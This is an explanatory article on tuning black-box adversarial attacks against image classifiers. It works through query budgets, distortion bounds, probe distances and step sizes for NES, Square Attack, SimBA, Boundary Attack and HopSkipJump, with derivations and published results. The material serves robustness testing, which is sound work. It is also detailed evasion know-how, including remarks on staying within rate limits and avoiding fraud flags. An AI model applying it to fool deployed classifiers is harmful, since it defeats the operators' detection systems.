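# Choosing attack settings for black-box adversarial attacks with few queries

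## What does an attacker with limited queries have to choose?

An adversarial attack causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake by slightly and deliberately changing its input. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In a typical example from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), a network correctly recognises a tiger cat but labels the picture a bus after a small change to the pixel values. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot look inside the classifier under attack, called the target model, and can only send it inputs and read its answers. One input and its answer make up a query.

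Black-box attacks have numerical settings, such as the size of each trial change, and a poor choice can ruin an attack that would otherwise work. Testing several values to find the best one uses queries, and an attacker limited to a thousand queries per image can use up most of them before the attack itself begins.

### What comes back from a query

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

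pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Attackers often track the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Once the margin falls below zero, the prediction is wrong.

An attacker with score access sees the probabilities or other scores, while one with label-only access sees just the predicted class. Brendel and colleagues argue that label-only access is the usual situation with deployed systems. Google's Cloud Vision service, which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), was one case in between. It returned scores for only some of the top classes, and those scores did not add up to 1.

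An attacker who sees only labels may need far more queries than one who sees all the probabilities. On a standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries when they could read all the probabilities. With labels alone, they succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries than that, but they still get much less information from each one than attacks that can read the probabilities.

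### What counts as success

An adversarial example is an input x′ that the target model misclassifies even though it lies within a small distance ε, the distortion bound, of a correctly classified input x. Two measures of distance are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so with a bound of 0.05, no pixel value can change by more than about 13 of its 255 brightness levels. The L2 norm, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change that is larger by one measure can be smaller by the other. Shifting every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.05 gives an L∞ distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of about 19, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by either measure.

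An attacker can choose an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, or a targeted attack, which has to produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder because the region of images that the model assigns to a given class can be narrow, as *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) notes. The label-only attack in *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reached a median L2 distance from the original image of 9.75 when untargeted and 71.99 when targeted, after 1,000 queries per image on an ImageNet model.

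The last part of the definition is the query budget, Q, the most queries the attacker may make for one input. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, write the task as an optimisation problem. An attacker with score access lowers the margin as far as possible while keeping the distortion within ε and the number of queries within Q. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure the margin, so they start from an image that the model already gets wrong and reduce the distortion as far as possible within Q queries.

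Price, rate limits and the risk of detection all restrict how many queries an attacker can make. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500 in 2018, so a million-query attack would cost about $2,400. Chen and colleagues mention that Google had a rate limit of 1,800 requests a minute, and that an operator may treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. Researchers set very different limits. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million queries per image in the attack that could read all the probabilities. Chen and colleagues allowed 25,000, while Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, allowed 5,000 in the black-box part of their test. Choosing settings becomes a serious problem when the limit is 1,000.

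### Three ways to attack

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reimplements 29 attacks that work by querying the target model. Three basic ideas are enough to understand how attackers choose their settings.

Gradient estimation requires access to the model's scores. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image moves the score fastest. Anyone with the model's code could compute it, but a black-box attacker has to estimate it. Measuring each value of a 299 × 299 colour image separately would take 536,406 queries per estimate, so Ilyas and colleagues sample instead, using natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker adds a pattern of random noise to the image and reads the score, subtracts the same pattern and reads it again, then repeats this with fresh patterns. An average of the patterns, weighted by the scores they produced, points roughly along the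 gradient. The attacker moves the image one step in that direction, limits the total change to each pixel to ε, and makes a new estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, so 1,000 queries allow 20 steps. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) makes the estimate easier by varying only a small square region and tiling it across the whole image.

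Random search also uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. The best-known version is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019). In its L∞ form, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes of colour change, then picks a square at a random position and moves every pixel in it to the limit ε allows, up or down at random for each colour channel. The attacker keeps the change if the margin falls and discards it otherwise, then tries another square. Each trial uses one query, and the squares get smaller as the attack goes on.

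Attacks that walk along the decision boundary need only the model's labels. In the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, the attacker starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, which can be random noise. The attacker then takes a random sideways step, keeping the distance to the original image constant, followed by a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Over many steps, the image moves closer to the original while staying near the boundary between right and wrong labels. HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, uses labels more efficiently. The attacker finds a point on the boundary by binary search, scatters trial points around it, and infers a direction from which of them keep the wrong label. The first round takes 100 trial points, and the number grows with the square root of the round number. Five rounds therefore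 need about 840 queries for trial points alone, and a sixth would exceed a budget of 1,000.

### The settings, and the bound that is not one of them

Seven settings recur across these attacks, though no single attack needs all of them.

| Setting | What it fixes | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe distance | How far trial points lie from the current image | 0.001 (Ilyas and colleagues) |
| Samples per step | Queries that go into one estimate of direction | 50 (Ilyas and colleagues); 100 at first, then rising (Chen and colleagues) |
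| Step size | How far the image then moves | 0.01 (Ilyas and colleagues) |
| Search dimension or patch size | How many independent values the attacker varies | A 64 × 64 region, tiled (Du and colleagues) |
| Momentum | How much of the previous direction carries over | 0.4 or 0.7 (Du and colleagues) |
| Schedule | How a setting changes as the attack proceeds | Squares shrink at eight set points (Andriushchenko and colleagues) |
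| Length of warm-up | Queries spent on preparation | 200 (Du and colleagues) |

Gradient estimation has the most settings of the three. It needs at least a probe distance, a number of samples and a step size, and often in practice a search dimension and a momentum value too. Square Attack has a fixed schedule and only one free number, the share of the image that the first squares cover. At a share of 5%, the first square on a 224 × 224 image would be 50 pixels wide. The Boundary Attack needs two lengths, one for the sideways step and one for the step towards the original. Chen and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as free of such settings because formulas supply the probe distance and the step size, though the user must still choose the starting number of samples.

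Published values are a poor guide when queries are scarce, because many come from experiments where queries were plentiful. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used a close relative of NES with a batch of 8,192 samples per step. The aim was to break defences, and there was no reason to limit queries. An attacker with 1,000 queries could not complete a single step with that batch size.

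The distortion bound, ε, is part of the test, so the attacker does not choose it, though code often lists it with the attack's settings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker may know and do. If the makers of a defence claim that it withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that needs a change of 2 does not refute them. Raising ε would make almost any attack look better tuned than it is. The distinction is a little less clear for label-only attacks, which reduce the distortion as they run, and the tester compares the final distance with ε afterwards. In the Boundary Attack paper, ε instead means the length of the step towards the original image, which the attacker does choose.

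### Why a grid search eats the budget

The usual way to tune an algorithm is a grid search, which means listing a few candidate values for each setting, running every combination and keeping the best. Suppose the budget is 1,000 queries and each trial run uses 50. Testing four values of one setting takes 200 queries, a fifth of the budget. Testing four values of each of two settings means running 16 combinations, which takes 800 queries and leaves 200 for the attack. With a third setting there are 64 combinations, which would take 3,200 queries.

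Tuning the settings one after another takes fewer queries, 400 for two settings, but it works only if the best value of one does not depend on the other. There is little reason to expect this. For example, a direction estimated from few samples is noisier and may need a smaller step. An attacker could also save some queries by continuing from the image that the best trial produced, but only 50 at most.

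The trials are also too short to compare settings reliably. With 50 samples per step, 50 queries are enough for one step of NES. The noise patterns are random, so a good setting can lose to a bad one by luck, and repeating the trials to average out the luck multiplies the number of queries again.

Published attacks can have more than three settings. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon et al., 2019) examines Bandits, a gradient-estimation attack with five. Moon and colleagues tested three values for each of three settings and kept the other two fixed. A full grid of three values for all five would have 243 combinations and take 12,150 queries at 50 per combination. In their tests, the success rate and query count varied more for Bandits than for their own attack, which has one setting. They suspect that gradient estimation is generally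 sensitive to its settings. The comparison deserves some caution because they were testing a rival against their own method, but it is consistent with how many settings an attacker using Bandits has to get right.

### When the choice can happen

An attacker can pick a setting at three moments. The first is before the attack, on source models, which the attacker controls and can query without using up the limited queries to the target. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) did this for a label-only attack, using automated configuration software to search for good values. The attacker is betting that values that work well on one model also work well on another. *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) offers some evidence for this, as it found that random noise in tiles worked best at the same tile size on every architecture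 tested. However, *RobustBlack* (2024) criticised researchers for mostly designing and testing black-box attacks on models without defences, and found that simple adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, withstands most leading attacks. Values tuned on undefended source models may therefore work poorly on a defended target.

An attacker can also choose settings during a warm-up, a short first phase on the target model itself. Du and colleagues use 200 queries per attack to choose the size of the tiled region. This gives information about the model being attacked, but uses a noticeable share of a small query budget.

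Finally, the attacker can adjust settings during the attack, using answers it has to collect anyway. In the Boundary Attack, the attacker shortens the sideways steps if far fewer than half of them keep the wrong label, and otherwise lengthens them. This takes almost no extra queries, but it requires enough steps to learn from, and the attacker still has to choose a starting value for the first steps.

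### Why testers should care

Most researchers run these attacks to find out how robust a model is, and a badly set attack misleads them by making a weak model look strong. Brendel and colleagues observed in 2017 that it is often extremely hard to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, since their inventors adapted those settings to older defences.

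Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers with a set of attacks that needs no manual tuning. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Tuning was only part of the reason, because they also changed the quantity that the attacks optimise and combined several attacks, most of them with full access to the model. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) offers a narrower comparison, also with full access. On one defended model, a standard gradient attack with a software library's default values left a robust accuracy of 35.0%, while the same type of attack left 17.3% after an automated search over its configuration. On another model the search brought no improvement, so defaults are sometimes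 adequate, but a tester cannot know that without trying other settings.

*A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (Hayes, 2018) shows how much the probe distance can affect an attack's success. It tests a gradient-estimation attack that compares each noisy image with the unchanged one, and varies only the probe distance. The attack succeeded on 9.88% of images at a distance of 0.01, and on 99.89% at 0.0001, with a median of 10,244 queries. Both runs allowed up to a million queries per image, so a tight budget does not explain the low success rate at 0.01. These attacks were targeted. If an untargeted attack had the same success rates on a model that classifies 90% of clean images correctly, a tester would report a robust accuracy (clean accuracy times the share of attacks that fail) of about 81% at 0.01 and 0.1% at 0.0001.

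## How does the allowed change trade against the number of queries?

An attacker can often trade a larger change to the image for fewer queries, or the reverse. Researchers commonly pose the attack in one of two ways, and the trade looks different in each.

In a fixed-bound attack, the tester sets ε in advance and the attacker looks for any misclassified image within that bound. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) formally defines the attack as ending as soon as the margin falls below zero and failing if the queries run out first. All successes within the bound count equally, however large the change.

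In a minimum-distance attack, the attacker keeps the image misclassified while reducing its distance from the original as far as the query budget allows. Zheng and colleagues use this form for label-only attacks, where the attacker cannot measure the margin, and the fixed-bound form for score-based attacks. A label-only attacker can still compute the distance without any queries.

### From distances to a success rate

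A minimum-distance attack has a success rate of 100% from the start unless the tester adds a distance limit. To compare it with a fixed-bound attack, the tester records, for each image, the smallest distance reached after a given number of queries. The success rate at ε is then the share of images whose distance is ε or less. Here is an invented example with five images:

| Image | Distance after 250 queries | After 500 | After 1,000 |
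|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| E | 40 | 33 | 27 |
| Success rate at ε = 5 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Success rate at ε = 10 | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The average distance after 1,000 queries is 10, mostly because of image E, and it doesn't determine either success rate. A median is a little more useful, but it gives only one point on the curve. HopSkipJump's median L2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 untargeted queries means that about half the images would count as successes at ε = 9.75. At ε = 5, the success rate could be anything up to about half.

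*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) compared its own attack, SimBA, with a minimum-distance attack on 50 images against Google Cloud Vision. To get a success rate for the minimum-distance attack, the paper set a limit equal to the largest L2 distance in any successful SimBA run and counted results within it as successes. After 5,000 queries, SimBA had succeeded on 70% of the images and the other attack on 25%. Every SimBA success met the limit automatically because the limit came from SimBA's own results, and the gap might be different at a tighter limit.

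Converting in the other direction is harder. Square Attack, for example, moves pixels straight to the limit ε. Its successes at one ε are little guide to how it would do at a smaller one, so the tester has to run it again.

### SimBA and the size of a step

SimBA is a good attack for studying the trade-off because its step size determines the distance almost exactly. The attacker needs score access and a set of perpendicular directions, each of length 1. A direction can be one colour value of one pixel or a smooth wave pattern across the whole image. The attacker picks an untried direction at random, adds a small multiple of it to the image, and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the same multiple, and drops the direction if that fails too.

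Guo and colleagues write the step size as ε, but ε_step avoids confusion with the distortion bound. After T steps, the total change δ is a sum of T terms at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared lengths add up:

‖δ‖₂² ≤ T · ε_step², and therefore ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √T · ε_step

If the attacker accepts every step, the L2 distance equals the step size times the square root of the number of steps. A dropped direction adds nothing to the distance. Under an L2 limit of 5, a step size of 0.2 allows (5 / 0.2)² = 625 accepted steps, and doubling it to 0.4 cuts that to about a quarter, or 156.

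The larger step has an advantage too. Guo and colleagues plotted the change in the true class's probability against step size for one ImageNet photograph and found that the average fall was almost proportional to the step. If that held throughout an attack, a step of 0.4 would lower the probability twice as much per query as a step of 0.2. But the attacker could take only a quarter as many steps within the limit, so the total fall would be half as large.

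| L2 limit of 5 | Step of 0.2 | Step of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted steps allowed | 625 | 156 |
| Queries, at 1.5 per step | About 940 | About 235 |
| Total fall in probability, if proportional to step size | 1 (reference) | About 0.5 |

A large step therefore suits an attacker with few queries, while a small step suits one with a tight distance limit. With a large step, the attack will succeed in fewer queries on an image that needs only a small change, but on an image that needs a big change it may reach the distance limit first, with most of the query budget unused.

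This suggests that an attacker can choose the step without using any queries, by picking the value that uses up both budgets at about the same time. With Q queries and about 1.5 queries per accepted step, that value is ε · √(1.5 / Q). For ε = 5, it is 0.19 at 1,000 queries and 0.39 at 250. Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per accepted step, but 1.5 can be too low for some sets of directions, because a direction that fails both ways uses two queries and leaves the image unchanged. In their plots, 98% of wave patterns lowered the probability when either added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single-pixel changes.

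Guo and colleagues did not test such a rule. They used a step of 0.2 throughout and judged the attack "not overly sensitive" to the choice. They left open a fuller theoretical analysis of the trade-off and a way to adapt the step during the attack to make the best use of both budgets.

Guo and colleagues' main results don't show what happens at a limit of 5 either. On a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, the single-pixel version succeeded on 98.6% of images, with an average of 1,665 queries and an average L2 distance of 3.98. But they allowed 10,000 iterations, and 10,000 steps of 0.2 can take an image as far as 20 from the original, so some of those successes may be well beyond 5. They point out that accepting a lower success rate or a larger distance can make a query count look better, so a reader needs all three numbers.

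### Loosening one budget at a time

Zheng and colleagues tested attacks with score access at distortion bounds (ε) from 1/255 to 32/255. At 1/255, Square Attack succeeded on 31% of images and the attack of Moon and colleagues on 27%, and no attack exceeded 31%. At 32/255, NES reached 79% and every other attack reached 100%. The attacks that also used a model the attacker controlled did better than the rest at every bound.

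At ε = 32/255 almost every attack works, so a badly chosen setting can have as high a success rate as a well-chosen one. At 1/255 most attacks fail on most images whatever the attacker does. Differences between settings are easiest to see between these values, and tuning at a large ε may be little help in choosing settings for a small one.

Zheng and colleagues ran untargeted L∞ attacks on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. Nearly all the attacks with score access eventually reached a high success rate, but the number of queries they needed varied widely. Square Attack needed the fewest of the attacks that use random search. AdvFlow, which draws its trial changes from a trained generative model, also reached a high success rate, but needed many queries for each image. The final success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack does with 1,000 queries.

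Among label-only attacks, CISA, which uses a second model to guide its search, reduced the remaining error most sharply over the first queries. Two older attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT, still had large errors after many queries. The error here is the mean squared difference between the original and adversarial images, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values. It can't be converted into a success rate at an L∞ bound, because the mean can be small even when a few values change a lot.

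Some images resisted every attack or took a very large number of queries. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues mapped the classes that the model predicts around easy and hard images. The hard images were far from the decision boundary, while the easy ones were close to it, often with small regions of several other classes nearby. The maps are flat slices through a space with many thousands of dimensions, so they illustrate the explanation but don't measure the distance in every direction. The explanation still makes geometric sense, because if the nearest misclassified image is further away than ε, no attack limited to ε can succeed, whatever its other settings or number of queries.

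### Two early attacks without a distortion limit

In 2018, Du and colleagues ran two attacks, ZOO and the query-limited attack (QL), with and without their limits on distance. ZOO estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time, and QL is the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues. The target model was InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier. Every run started from a plain grey image and aimed at one of 1,000 classes.

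| Attack | Average queries | Average L2 distance | Average L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 111,218 | 1.67 | 0.022 |
| ZOO without its distance penalty | 77,513 | 2.04 | 0.024 |
| QL | 3,948 | 14.36 | 0.050 |
| QL without its L∞ limit | 3,770 | 18.91 | 0.169 |

ZOO needed 30% fewer queries and QL only about 5% fewer, although QL's largest pixel change more than tripled. Du and colleagues did not investigate the difference, but the two restrictions work differently. ZOO minimises a quantity that includes a penalty for distance from the starting image, so every step balances reaching the target class against staying close to that image. Removing the penalty changes the direction of every step.

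QL has no such penalty, only a cap of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value. With the step size of 0.01 that Ilyas and colleagues used, a value has to move five steps in the same direction to reach the cap, and the other values can keep moving after that. Moving every value of a 299 × 299 colour image by the full 0.05 would give an L2 distance of about 26, but the average was 14.36, so the cap probably didn't hold QL back. Most of its queries went on finding a direction, which would explain why Du and colleagues saved far more by searching a smaller space. Their Region Attack averaged 1,701 queries.

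Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest. A grey starting image is also an unusual test, because there is no photograph for the result to resemble.

### Recent results

For some newer attacks, the distortion limit makes a very large difference. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) present an attack that goes through the image pixel by pixel, in an order suggested by another model. At each pixel, the attacker tries all eight ways of moving the three colour values up or down by ε and keeps the best. They allowed at most 20,000 queries, with either ε = 4/255 or no distortion limit.

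| Target model | Success rate and average queries at ε = 4/255 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.0%, 13,152 | 99.9%, 980 |
| VGG19-BN | 84.7%, 6,662 | 99.9%, 477 |
| ViT-Base | 37.8%, 16,096 | 100.0%, 1,620 |

The contrast with QL makes sense given how GreedyPixel works. A QL step changes every pixel at once, so small changes can add up. GreedyPixel uses eight queries on each pixel, so 20,000 queries cover 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet picture, and 1,000 queries cover 125. If each of those pixels can change by only 4/255, the total effect is small. Removing the limit also made the changes much easier to see. In a study with 30 participants, Wang and colleagues counted 49 of 50 altered ImageNet pictures as indistinguishable from the originals with the 4/255 limit, and 20 of 50 without it.

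Using more than about 100,000 queries per image on ImageNet, or 10,000 on CIFAR-10, where images are much smaller, barely raised the success rate. Most successful attacks needed relatively few queries, and the extra queries went mainly to images on which the attack had not yet succeeded.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) varies the allowed change and the number of queries separately. The attack alters an image through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and bounds the change in the generator's internal representation of the image rather than in its pixels. Loosening that bound from 0.02 to 0.1 lowered the target model's accuracy from 78.9% to 22.4%, and loosening it further brought no gain. Raising the number of queries per step from 30 to 240 lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 7.4%. Once loosening the bound stops helping, an attacker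 should add queries instead.

The opposite seems to hold for a model with a strong defence. *RobustBlack* reports results at several combinations of ε and query budget for TREMBA, an attack that searches a small space of patterns learned on other models. The standard budget is about 4,000 queries, and both target models are ResNet-50s.

| ε | Query budget | Success rate, undefended model | Success rate, adversarially trained model |
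|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Standard | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| 4/255 | Four times standard | Not reported | 5.2% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 99.5% | 9.5% |
| 16/255 | Standard | 99.8% | 32.7% |
| 16/255 | Twice standard | 99.9% | 37.8% |

On the adversarially trained model, four times as many queries raised TREMBA's success rate by less than 2 percentage points at 4/255, while four times the distance raised it by 29. *RobustBlack* calls the effect of doubling the queries negligible. That is fair for BASES, another attack in the same test, which went from 13.8% to 14.1%, but less so for TREMBA, which gained 5 points at 16/255. Extra queries helped TREMBA more once the bound was loose enough for it to succeed fairly often. Since the tester sets ε, an attacker facing a well-defended model at 4/255 can't gain much from more queries, at least with TREMBA.

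## How should probes be sized when the model returns scores?

An attacker with score access can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images, called probes. If a probe is too close to the current image, rounding can hide the difference between their scores. If it is too far away, the difference reflects how the score changes over a long distance and is a poor estimate of the slope at the current image. The attacker also has to decide how many probes to use before each step and how many independent values to vary.

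### The NES estimate

In the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker estimates the gradient from pairs of probes on opposite sides of the current image:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

- x is the current image, written as a list of d numbers.
- F is the score that the attacker wants to change, such as the probability of a class.
- uᵢ is a pattern of random noise, made of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
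- σ is the probe distance.
- n is the number of pairs, so one estimate uses 2n queries.
- ĝ is the estimated gradient.

For a small σ, the difference between the two scores in a pair is about 2σ times the slope of F along uᵢ, so the slope sets the weight of each pattern. With enough patterns, the average approaches the true gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples per estimate, but it is unclear whether a sample is one point or a pair. In their text, they count single points, which makes 25 pairs, but their pseudocode uses 50 pairs, which would take 100 queries per estimate and allow half as many steps on the same query budget.

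The value of σ is much smaller than the distance the image moves. A pattern of d such draws has a Euclidean length of about √d, which is 518 for a 299 × 299 colour image (d = 268,203). With σ = 0.001, each value changes by about 0.001 but the whole image moves by 0.52. An ordinary image file can't store changes of 0.001 accurately, because its 256 brightness levels are 0.0039 apart. Research classifiers usually accept decimal values, so the problem doesn't show up in most experiments.

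### The best distance along one direction

The simplest estimate of a slope uses one probe and the score of the current image. The attacker subtracts the current score from the probe's score and divides by μ, the full Euclidean distance between the current image and the probe. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, split the error of this estimate into two parts.

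One part of the error in the slope estimate comes from curvature. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, the score at a probe a distance μ away differs from a straight-line prediction by at most Lμ²/2. Dividing by μ to estimate the slope leaves an error of at most Lμ/2, a bound that grows with μ.

The other part comes from errors in the scores themselves. If each score is wrong by at most η, the difference between two scores is wrong by at most 2η. Dividing by μ gives 2η/μ, which shrinks with the distance. Together:

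error ≤ Lμ/2 + 2η/μ

The sum is smallest where its derivative, L/2 − 2η/μ², equals zero. That gives μ = 2√(η/L), and the bound there is 2√(Lη).

Suppose that L = 2 and the target model rounds its scores to four decimals, so η = 0.00005. The best distance is then 2√0.000025 = 0.01, and the error is at most 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the model rounded to two decimals instead, the best distance would be ten times as large.

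| Decimals in the scores | η | Best μ for L = 2 | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.0000005 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Small errors in μ don't matter much. With four decimals, setting μ to 0.02 or 0.005 raises the bound from 0.02 to 0.025, but setting it to 0.1 or 0.001 raises the bound to 0.101. This tolerance for small errors helps because an attacker can read η off the number of decimals but has to guess L. A guess four times too high halves μ, which raises the bound by a quarter.

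Shi and colleagues also found a way to choose the distance without knowing L. Their test needs the current score f(0) and the scores at distances h and 4h:

r = |f(4h) − 4f(h) + 3f(0)| / 8η

On a straight slope the three terms cancel, so r measures how large the effect of curvature is compared with the score error. If r is below 1.5, h is too short and the search multiplies it by four. If r is above 6, h is too long and the search divides it by four. Because of the factor of four, each further trial in the same direction needs only one new query. In the worked example, the search starts at h = 0.008, where r would be about 2, give or take 1 for rounding. Three or four queries would usually be enough. Shi and colleagues tested this on standard optimisation problems but not on classifiers, where curvature can differ from one direction to the next.

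The formula may also explain why the one-sided attack that Hayes tested did much better at a probe distance of 0.0001 than at 0.01. If the classifier returned its scores at full precision, η was tiny and curvature caused most of the error at 0.01.

### What changes with paired probes

With probes at equal distances on both sides, the curvature terms cancel, and the remaining error depends on how fast the curvature changes. If that rate is at most M, the bound becomes Mμ²/6 + η/μ, as Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) show in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*. This bound is smallest at μ = ∛(3η/M).

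With η = 0.00005 and M = 2, the best probe distance is 0.042 and the error is at most 0.0018. The probes are about four times as far away as in the one-sided case, and the error bound is eleven times smaller.

For NES on the 299 × 299 image, dividing 0.042 by √d gives a σ of about 0.00008. Berahas and colleagues analysed the average over many random patterns, in which the errors of single patterns partly cancel. They recommend σ = ∛(η / (√d · M)), which gives 0.0036 with the same numbers. Ilyas and colleagues used 0.001, which lies between the two.

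Paired probes also use more queries, because each direction takes two. With 50 queries, an attacker can test 25 directions with paired probes, or 49 with one-sided probes that share a single query for the current image. If the scores are precise enough for very short probes, curvature hardly matters, and testing more directions helps more than pairing.

Papers disagree about whether pairing helps. Ilyas and colleagues write that it has improved NES in practice, while *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (2019) says it does not approximate the gradient better. They may be comparing pairing with different baselines. The unpaired NES formula multiplies each noise pattern by the raw score, so if every score is near 0.9, the sum is mostly 0.9 times random noise. Pairing removes this problem, but so does subtracting the current image's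 score. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes this one-sided formula as widely used. That paper studies a defence that alters scores on purpose, in which case η is no longer just rounding error.

### How close an estimate gets to the gradient

Even exact slopes along 50 directions give little information about a gradient with 268,203 components. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For short probes and exact scores, this cosine follows from the formula for ĝ.

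Each term of the estimate is (uᵢ · g)uᵢ, where g is the true gradient. On average, the part of ĝ that lies along g has the same length as g. The rest is random, and its squared length is about d/n times that of g. So the squared length of the whole estimate is about (1 + d/n) times that of g, and

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + d/n) = √(n / (n + d))

With n = 50 directions, or 100 queries in pairs, the cosine is about 0.014 on a 299 × 299 colour image and 0.064 on a 64 × 64 colour tile, which has 12,288 values. With 25 directions, or 50 queries, it falls to about 0.010 and 0.045.

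If the gradient's values roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate with a cosine of 0.014 gets the sign right for about 50.4% of them. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave a random 20% of the values their true sign and the rest a random one, so about 60% were correct overall. A single step of 0.05 then fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. An attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient, but a single NES estimate on the full image falls well short of 60% correct signs, so the attack has to add up many steps.

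A better probe distance cannot fix the error that comes from having too few directions. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, derived a three-part error bound for a similar estimate. The part from noise in the scores shrinks as the probe distance grows, while the part from curvature increases. The part from having too few directions doesn't depend on the probe distance.

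An attacker also can't do much better by combining the same random probes more cleverly. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES comes close to least squares, the best general method when nothing else is known about the gradient. The proven bound is very loose for images of ImageNet size, but a direct calculation supports the conclusion. Least squares would have a cosine of about √(n/d), which for 50 directions on the full image is also 0.014.

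### More samples or more steps

With a budget of Q queries and 2n queries per step, the attacker can take Q/(2n) steps. Increasing n makes each step more accurate but reduces the number of steps.

If the gradient stayed the same throughout the attack, the split between the number of steps and the number of pairs per step would hardly matter, as long as the attacker adjusted the step size. Twenty steps with 25 pairs each use 500 noise patterns, and so do two steps with 250 pairs each. Since noisy steps are nearly at right angles to each other, the distance they cover together grows with the square root of their number, as it does in SimBA. An attacker who takes five times as many steps should therefore divide the step size by √5.

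| Pairs per step | Steps with 1,000 queries | Cosine, full image | Cosine, 64 × 64 tile | Relative step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 1.4 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.141 | 3.2 |

In each row, the combined steps have a cosine with the true gradient of about 0.043 on the full image and 0.20 on the tile. Where the gradient is constant, 1,000 queries on the full image therefore make about 4% as much progress as a move of the same length along the true gradient, however the attacker divides the queries among steps.

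Similar arithmetic gives a starting value for the step size in an L∞ attack. If each value moves up or down by a fixed amount at every step, mostly at random, then after T steps it will typically be √T times that amount from where it began. A step size of ε/√T makes this distance equal to the limit, ε. For ε = 0.05, the step size is 0.011 for 20 steps, close to the 0.01 that Ilyas and colleagues used, and 0.005 for 100 steps. This calculation assumes a constant gradient, and they did not test it.

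In practice the gradient changes as the image moves, which favours more frequent steps, but it changes slowly. *Prior Convictions* measured a cosine of about 0.9 between the true gradients at successive NES steps. An attacker can therefore keep using old measurements instead of collecting a full new set at each step. The Bandits attack, introduced in the same paper, keeps a running estimate of the gradient, corrects it with two queries, moves the image and repeats.

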